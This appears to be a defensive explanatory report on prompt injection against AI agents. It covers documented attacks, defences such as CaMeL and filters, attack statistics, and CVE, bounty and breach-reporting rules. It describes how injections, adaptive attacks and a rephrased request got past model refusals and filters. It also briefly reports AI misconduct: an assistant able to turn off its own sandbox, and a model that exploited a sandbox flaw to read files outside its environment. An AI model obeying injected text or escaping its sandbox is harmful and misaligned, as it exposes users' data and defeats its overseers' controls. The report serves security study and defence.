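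Those who think the danger is understated can reply that this kind of theft is the least likely to be recorded. An injection may leave no malicious program behind, the agent uses its normal permissions, and the data may go out through a trusted service. The vendor can then fix the flaw on its own servers without listing it publicly. Researchers have also collected GitHub issues containing injected instructions, which shows that people are trying such attacks outside the laboratory. Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because companies are still connecting agents to more of their data.

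The lack of known victims is fair evidence that criminals still rarely use prompt injection to take over accounts, send themselves refunds or publish software. These attacks leave visible effects, so if they were common, some victims would probably have come forward. Instagram users noticed when they could not log in, and a monitoring company spotted Cline's tampered release within minutes. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the silent copying of emails and files is rare, because the owner may have no way to notice it.

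## Which defences work, and how far?

Companies may never notice a theft, so they need a way to choose defences that doesn't rely on their losses. They can ask how much each defence depends on the model behaving well. Rich Harang of the chip company Nvidia advises builders to "assume the LLM is vulnerable", according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025). Some defences would hold even if the model followed every instruction it read, while others work only when the model recognizes an attack.

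### Checks outside the model

Sharbat, one of the Zenity researchers who attacked the copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent, told the same conference that companies often filter a model's input and output, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". Ordinary code can fill that gap. The table shows how five such measures perform against documented cases.

| Measure | A case it would have stopped | A case it would not have stopped |
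|---|---|---|
| Login required by default | Langflow's CVE-2026-9198, which gave any caller an administrator's access | Langflow's CVE-2026-33017, because shared chatbots had to work without a login |
| Identity check outside the conversation | The takeovers through Instagram's recovery tool | EchoLeak, because the employee using Copilot was genuine |
| The requesting user's permissions instead of a service account's | The Slack agents that acted through over-privileged accounts | The ServiceNow ticket attack, because the administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket |
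| Short-lived credentials | The unauthorized Cline release, if the thief took the token days earlier | The attack on Claude Code Action, because an attacker could use the stolen credentials at once |
| Limits on where data may go | Reprompt, in which Copilot opened the attacker's web address | The leak through GitHub's MCP server, because the data left through GitHub itself |

Using the requesting user's permissions takes the most work, because the tool has to track whom the agent is serving at each step. It is still worth doing because a valid credential may give the agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains.

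Short-lived credentials help only if attackers can't return to steal new ones. They would have protected Drift's customers if the attackers had copied Salesloft's store of tokens once and then lost access to it. Restricting where a tool can send data fails when a permitted site forwards the data elsewhere, which was the flaw in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

None of these checks stops the model from following a stranger's instructions. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps the stranger's text away from the model that controls the tools. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but is given no emails, web pages or files. A quarantined model reads those but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name and is never given their contents.

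Google DeepMind's researchers found a gap in this design. If the quarantined model has to find a recipient's address in a document, an injection there can make it return the attacker's address, and the agent will send the file to the attacker. In 2025 they presented CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the mechanism. At the lamp shop, it could work like this:

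1. The shop's standing request is to answer each support email with the status of the order it mentions. The privileged model sees this request but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract the order number, look up the order, write a reply and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags the text as a stranger's.
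3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an order number. The interpreter rejects anything that doesn't have the format of an order number.
4. The interpreter looks up the order and tags the record with the name of the customer who may read it. Anything computed from the record inherits the tag.
5. Before the reply goes out, the interpreter compares the tag with the recipient. If the order belongs to someone else, it blocks the email or asks an employee.

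An email that demands a refund fails because the program has no refund step. An email that names another customer's order triggers the lookup, but the interpreter blocks the reply. The shop still has to verify the sender, since CaMeL, like any other program, would accept a forged address. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules about who may read what. Willison, who calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees, is nervous about leaving that job to users.

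*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarizes CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it is designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

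An independent test found a similar trade-off. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that a program rewrote after each failure. CaMeL gave the best overall protection, but it also reduced functionality the most on four of the five models.

AgentDojo probably understates that loss in performance. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* contains 60 longer tasks that all require this, and CaMeL's performance dropped severely on them. The lamp shop would have the same problem if a customer's email asked where a lamp was and also asked for it to be sent to a new address. The privileged model writes its program before the email is read, so the program would have no step for changing the address.

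#### What researchers added in 2026

Several groups have extended CaMeL to harder settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies it to agents that work together. Its tests confirmed that the original design requires every tool description to specify the format of the tool's results, because the privileged model writes code to process results before seeing any. Specifying the formats is a modest task that developers do once for each set of tools.

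*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. The planner has to write a branch in advance for anything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

An attacker could not add steps to these programs but could still influence which branch the agent took. In one test, the agent clicked on an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice and landed on a malicious site. CaMeL's rules about data are hard to apply to clicks because a click has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues left these rules out, so their result shows what separation achieves without them.

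*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines the separation mathematically. In a two-model agent, an injection cannot add a tool call, but without tags, the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply that the program was already going to send. With tags, the software blocks that reply, but it also blocks the harmless version because both draw on the notes.

Tags that follow only the data miss some leaks. If a program sends one of two harmless messages depending on a private fact, the recipient can infer the fact. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, offers a sound guarantee for every program an agent might write.

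CaMeL also requires developers to rebuild their agent. Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules, can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Its designers report that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to defeat Progent succeeded no more often, though they tried only one template. Ma and colleagues' refined attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence. Progent is therefore a less complete defence than CaMeL, but much easier to adopt.

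### Building agents that can do less

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can be made reliably safe, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to achieve this.

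| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Request an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a simple answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
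| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads outside text | Corrupt values that the other model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the text that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the lookup, but not the answer's wording |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends the action selector or context minimization for a customer-service chatbot. With the action selector, the chatbot might send a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. With context minimization, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database search, delete the message, and then write a quote from the search results. Any plea for a huge discount would be gone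 before the model wrote the price. The paper argues from the design of these systems and illustrates its argument with ten case studies, but it doesn't measure attacks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

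Unlike the lethal trifecta, Meta's rule also covers harmful actions. The lamp shop's agent reads strangers' emails, can reach the payment system and can send refunds, so it needs supervision even if it never leaks an address. To comply, the shop could restrict the agent to preparing refunds for an employee to approve. Meta also lets an agent change its properties partway through a task. For example, it could research on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

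Instagram's recovery assistant, which Meta introduced about five months after publishing the rule, seems to have had all three properties. It took requests from strangers, had access to the recovery system and could start a password reset. The rule would have allowed this with reliable validation. Here the validation was a comparison of email addresses, which failed. A company can therefore nominally follow the rule and still depend on one piece of code working correctly. Meta warns that the rule does not replace giving an agent as few permissions as possible.

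### Filters and trained resistance

Most products also try to make the model resist injections, or use a second model to filter them out. These defences appeal to vendors because they do not restrict what the agent can do, but they work only some of the time.

If a filter misses 1% of injections and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 99.3% for 500 attempts.

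| Attempts | Filter that misses 1% | Filter that misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make 500 attempts. This is why Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade". If a filter were ten times as good, the attacker would need only about ten times as many emails.

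An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, because repetition helps an attacker a great deal. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures showing that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. The last figure would have been over 99% if the attempts had been independent, so presumably every attempt failed in some of the tested situations.

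#### Attacks that adapt

An attacker can also learn from failed attempts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against such attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the best versions and tried again. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

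The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two methods that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but they let through over 95% of the adapted ones. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The human participants beat every defence they faced.

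These results are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power, who in some tests could see the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. Some of the defences were also meant to stop users from extracting harmful information, which is a different problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Ma and colleagues tested a more limited attacker, who had six rounds to rewrite an attack and learned only whether each attempt had worked. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, 4.6% of the rewritten attacks got through. PIGuard and another filter also removed so much harmless text that the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks.

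A model's own refusals can be just as easy to bypass. At Black Hat, the coding assistant Cursor refused Zenity's request to search a project for secret keys, then complied when the researcher described the keys differently. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells protection for agents, concluded that "AI guardrails are soft" and recommended limits that a model cannot cross.

#### What the newest models resist

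Newer models are much harder to trick, though the results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

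A later model, Opus 5, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

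This is real progress, and it makes the failure rates of 2025 a poor guide to current products. But even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks. Attackers will also look for scenarios that Anthropic left out, and the browser result applies to Anthropic's own software.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely followed prompt injections typed directly into the chat but did so more often when they arrived through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Support agents and coding assistants face attacks mainly through tools and outside content. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

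### Human approval and sandboxes

Requiring a person's approval can stop an action when neither the design nor the model can be trusted to do so. An owner who read each request would probably have noticed Claude opening private projects in the attack on GitHub's MCP server. Approval fails when the attacker gives it, as with BodySnatcher, or when the approval prompt doesn't show what will happen, as in the flaw Wiz found in Claude Code.

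Approval also fails when people stop reading what they approve. If the lamp shop's developer has to approve 200 replies a day and one attack arrives each month, the developer will see about 6,000 harmless replies for every harmful one, so approving without reading will almost always be the right choice. The CaMeL paper calls this user fatigue. Willison points out that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. These are reasons to expect approval to weaken, though neither paper measures how fast.

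The remedy is to ask for approval less often, because people are more likely to read three requests a day than 200. CaMeL can send a reply to a known recipient without asking, and ask only when the recipient is unfamiliar. The lamp shop could require approval for refunds but let the agent answer questions about delivery times by itself.

A sandbox works without anyone having to pay attention. If Langflow had run visitors' code in a well-designed one, the attackers could still have executed programs but might not have reached the server's credentials. But a sandbox only restricts what runs inside it. Claude Code Action had a tool that ran outside its sandbox, and Cursor's assistant could turn its own off. The sandbox's boundary can also have flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited such a flaw during an outside partner's test to read files outside its environment, an incident the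 company rates as low in severity.

Sandboxes do little to protect support chatbots, because a chatbot that refunds the wrong person is using a tool its owner deliberately gave it. The limit has to be in the payment tool, which can reject a refund that doesn't match an order.

### Do strict limits make agents useless?

People buy agents to handle work they have not planned in detail, and Li and colleagues argue that most defences would prevent this. In their test, AgentDyn, the material an agent reads includes helpful instructions, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Filters that could not distinguish these from attacks reduced the agents' success almost to zero. Agents whose plans were fixed in advance could not react to what they found, and Progent did not reliably choose the right permissions when there were many tools. The researchers judged that none of the nine defences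 in the main comparison was both safe and useful enough for real deployment. Li had led the design of two that did badly, PIGuard and the planning system DRIFT, so the test was not arranged to favour the researchers' own work.

One reply is that many agents don't need this freedom. A shop knows in advance that customers will ask about deliveries, returns and damaged items, so it can write a safe procedure for each and pass other requests to an employee, as it did before. Identity checks and individual permissions limit legitimate use even less, because no honest customer needs access to another customer's order.

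Agents lose some performance under these defences because the engineering is immature. CaMeL works better when tools are properly documented, and Foerster and colleagues found that stronger planning models substantially improved their agent's results. A defence that was too restrictive in early 2026 may be acceptable with a later model.

These replies are weaker for a personal assistant or a coding agent, because its owner wants it to decide what to do. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Under their rewritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard failed 17.3% of the time when the request spelled out everything, and 54.2% when the request told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as the items on a to-do list. An attack can look like one more item on that list, which leaves a filter nothing to detect. Progent and DRIFT held up much better on these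 open requests, largely because they often allowed the agent only to read. This kept the user safe but prevented the agent from completing items that required an action.

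## Who has to fix these flaws and tell the people affected?

The lamp shop can limit what its agent may do, but it cannot fix an error in software that another company wrote. It depends on that company to fix the error and announce it.

### From discovery to public notice

Suppose a researcher finds that the shop's orchestration tool lets strangers read the stored passwords.

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker and keeps it confidential while the maker works on a fix.
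2. The maker reproduces the attack, rates its severity and may reserve a CVE number, which stays unpublished for now.
3. The maker writes the fix. If customers run the tool on their own servers, the maker releases a new version and each customer has to install it. If the maker hosts the tool, it updates its own servers and protects every customer at once.
4. The maker publishes an advisory and the CVE record, and the researcher usually publishes an account of the attack.

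Once a flaw in installed software becomes public, customers need to update before attackers exploit it. The first attack on Sysdig's Langflow decoys came about 20 hours after the advisory. A cloud vendor can fix a flaw before announcing it, which leaves attackers little to gain from the announcement. But the vendor can also choose not to announce it, because the fix works whether or not customers know about it.

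For some products, the vendor fixes some systems and customers have to fix others. ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher on the systems it hosts, while customers with their own servers had to install the update. If a customer's workflow file specifies an exact version of a coding agent in a build pipeline, the vendor's fix has no effect until somebody edits that file, even though the agent may look like a cloud service.

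A customer may still have work to do after a cloud vendor has fully fixed a flaw, because the fix does not cancel a password that a thief has already copied. The customer needs to know that the flaw existed, and for how long, to work out which logs to search and which keys to replace.

### When a flaw gets a CVE number

Several kinds of organization, including software makers, can assign CVE numbers. Under the CVE Program's rules, in force since 25 August 2026, the maker usually gets the first opportunity. Its refusal is not final, at least on paper. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that organization has up to 72 hours to get someone else to assign a number.

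Under the CVE rules, no one may refuse to give a flaw a CVE number solely because it is in a cloud service or an AI product. Records for products that exist only as hosted services carry a special tag. The rules recommend disclosing a flaw and giving it a number if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Vendors differ because this is only a recommendation. Microsoft gave numbers to EchoLeak and SearchLeak, though customers had nothing to install.

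OpenAI's assignment policy (2025) takes the opposite approach: "We will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues." The company generally assigns IDs to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, if someone outside the company reports them. AgentForger, the attack on ChatGPT's workspace builder, would therefore normally get no ID. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't assign IDs to such flaws because customers have nothing to install, not because of the technology. That reasoning is consistent with the ban, but less consistent with the recommendation to disclose flaws that could cause significant harm.

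No CVE rule mentions prompt injection by name, but an injection can qualify for a CVE number like any other attack if it exploits a weakness in a product and damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg, lists a GitLab flaw classified as improper handling of text used to prompt a model. The record for that flaw gives three ranges of affected versions, so customers can tell whether they need to update. Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, mention a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a number. The working group behind the playbook stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

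Default settings are harder to classify. The rules recommend treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities but allow an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. ServiceNow had documented the agent discovery that Costello used in his ticket attack, so it could rely on that exception. However, the default was not widely known among customers.

### Which prompt injections earn a bounty?

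Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do. An injection that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is critical if it requires "no user interaction" and important if the victim has to click. These ratings are guidelines, and Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical even though it needed a click. Microsoft does not count getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, as a vulnerability. The December 2024 version of its Copilot bounty paid only for flaws rated critical or important.

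Google started a separate bounty programme for AI products in October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of injections that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. Basic rewards go up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek.

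OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. Its separate safety bounty accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent", even when the problem does not meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability. A researcher can therefore be paid for a finding that never appears in the CVE catalogue. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI may also consider a reward for harms outside the listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy.

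Anthropic and GitHub both paid researchers for reporting Comment and Control, the attacks on coding agents in build pipelines, but told them the problem was a limit of the product's design. Anthropic did publish an advisory with a CVE number for the leak through Hugging Face's download counter. That flaw bypassed a restriction customers had set, so it is easier to describe as a specific error with a specific fix.

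### A known limit or an unannounced flaw?

Vendors can argue that a CVE number is useful only for a weakness that someone can identify and fix. Any language model can be misled by text, and a CVE record of that fact would not help a customer choose which version to install. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes this argument about attacks on models in general. Vendors also cannot know which tools a customer's agent needs, and blocking every risky combination would remove much of what customers pay for.

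Announcements also take time to read. At a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants who handle flaw reports said AI had sharply increased their workload, which was now hard to sustain. Several speakers warned that more published flaws did not mean more danger. On this view, a notice about a cloud flaw that the vendor has already fixed distracts customers from updates they need to install.

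Researchers can reply that customers cannot protect themselves from a flaw nobody has announced. If a vendor considers a flaw permanent, customers need the warning even more, because their own restrictions are the only remaining defence. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google responded to Comment and Control by adding protective instructions to the agent's prompt. The agent kept the same tools. A customer who knew this could remove secrets from the job or stop outsiders from starting it.

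The vendors' argument is strong for models but weaker for products built on them. NVIDIA itself says that any CVE number should go to the application or framework, and the flaws in Copilot and the GitHub agents were at that level. Customers can also keep the number of notices they read manageable by using the tag for hosted services to filter those records.

Blaming the customer's configuration is fair when the customer chose the setting after a clear warning, but not when the vendor chose it as the default or the customer could not have learned what it allowed.

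### Breach laws protect personal data

The law often requires companies to report a breach of personal data, even if they never disclose the flaw behind it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any security breach that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure or access. If the lamp shop's support agent emailed customers' addresses to a stranger, the shop would have 72 hours after learning of it to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers was high, the shop would also have to tell them without undue delay. If a supplier hosted the agent, the supplier would have to alert the shop, which would then notify the authority.

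Every US state has its own breach law, which typically applies when someone obtains a person's name together with a listed item, such as a Social Security number or bank details. Many also cover a username or email address with a password. Leaking a list of names and lamp orders might therefore require notice under the GDPR but not in many states. Deadlines and definitions vary, so one incident can require several different notices.

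After the Instagram takeovers, Meta notified users electronically on 19 June 2026, 19 days after it discovered the breach, according to the Maine Attorney General. The state's form has a space for the types of information obtained together with a name, but Meta's entry lists none. The register shows how many people were affected but not how the recovery tool failed.

Breach laws generally do not cover a stolen key for an AI model or a tampered release, unless the attacker also reaches personal data. If Cline is right that nobody took user data, these laws probably did not require it to notify anyone of its unauthorized release.

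### The EU's new duty to report attacks

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected hardware and software, covers part of this gap. Its reporting duties began as planned on 11 September 2026. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, opened the reporting website that day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

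Manufacturers must report two kinds of event, which ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines. One is a flaw in their product that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting. The other is an incident with a severe impact on the product's security. Neither depends on personal data. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

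| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

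The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, not to the public. Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer doesn't do this in time, the authorities may inform users themselves.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the duty also applies to products sold before the law took effect and to products the manufacturer no longer supports. The duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, so manufacturers don't have to search their old products for signs of attack. It therefore doesn't cover attacks that nobody notices, such as the silent copying of emails.

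| Event | Do breach laws apply? | Does the Cyber Resilience Act require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies customers' addresses through a flaw in an installed support agent | GDPR usually yes; US states only for certain data | Yes, by the agent's maker |
| A thief uses a flaw in an orchestration tool to steal a company's AI key | Only if the thief also reaches personal data | Yes, by the tool's maker |
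| An attacker adds malicious code to a coding assistant's official release | Only if the code reaches personal data | Probably, as a severe incident |
| A researcher demonstrates an attack on test data and the maker fixes the flaw | No | No |

The Act generally does not cover services that people use only through a browser, though it can cover cloud functions that a product needs to work. Free software is also partly exempt, because the Act's duties for manufacturers apply to software supplied commercially. According to Markovic, the reporting duty will apply to "stewards", the Act's term for organizations that support open-source projects, from 11 December 2027.

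Most of the Act's other rules also start on that date, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. Makers of products covered by the Act will then have to fix flaws during a product's support period. Once an update is available, they will generally have to publish information about the flaw it fixes, even if nobody exploited it. Until then, the reporting duty does not cover flaws that have only been demonstrated, which make up most of the known cases in agents, coding assistants and support chatbots.

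### Official guidance on agents

Private companies do not have to follow the advice that governments have issued specifically for agents. This includes the 2026 guidance on keys and permissions from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners such as CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It also includes David C's advice for the UK centre on limiting a model's privileges.

In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing agents. The catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies but voluntary for private companies.

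OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued a list of the top ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. The first three are attackers changing an agent's goal, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. The list has no legal force, but a customer can write it into a contract. A regulator could also consult such guidance when deciding whether a company's security was "appropriate", as the GDPR requires.
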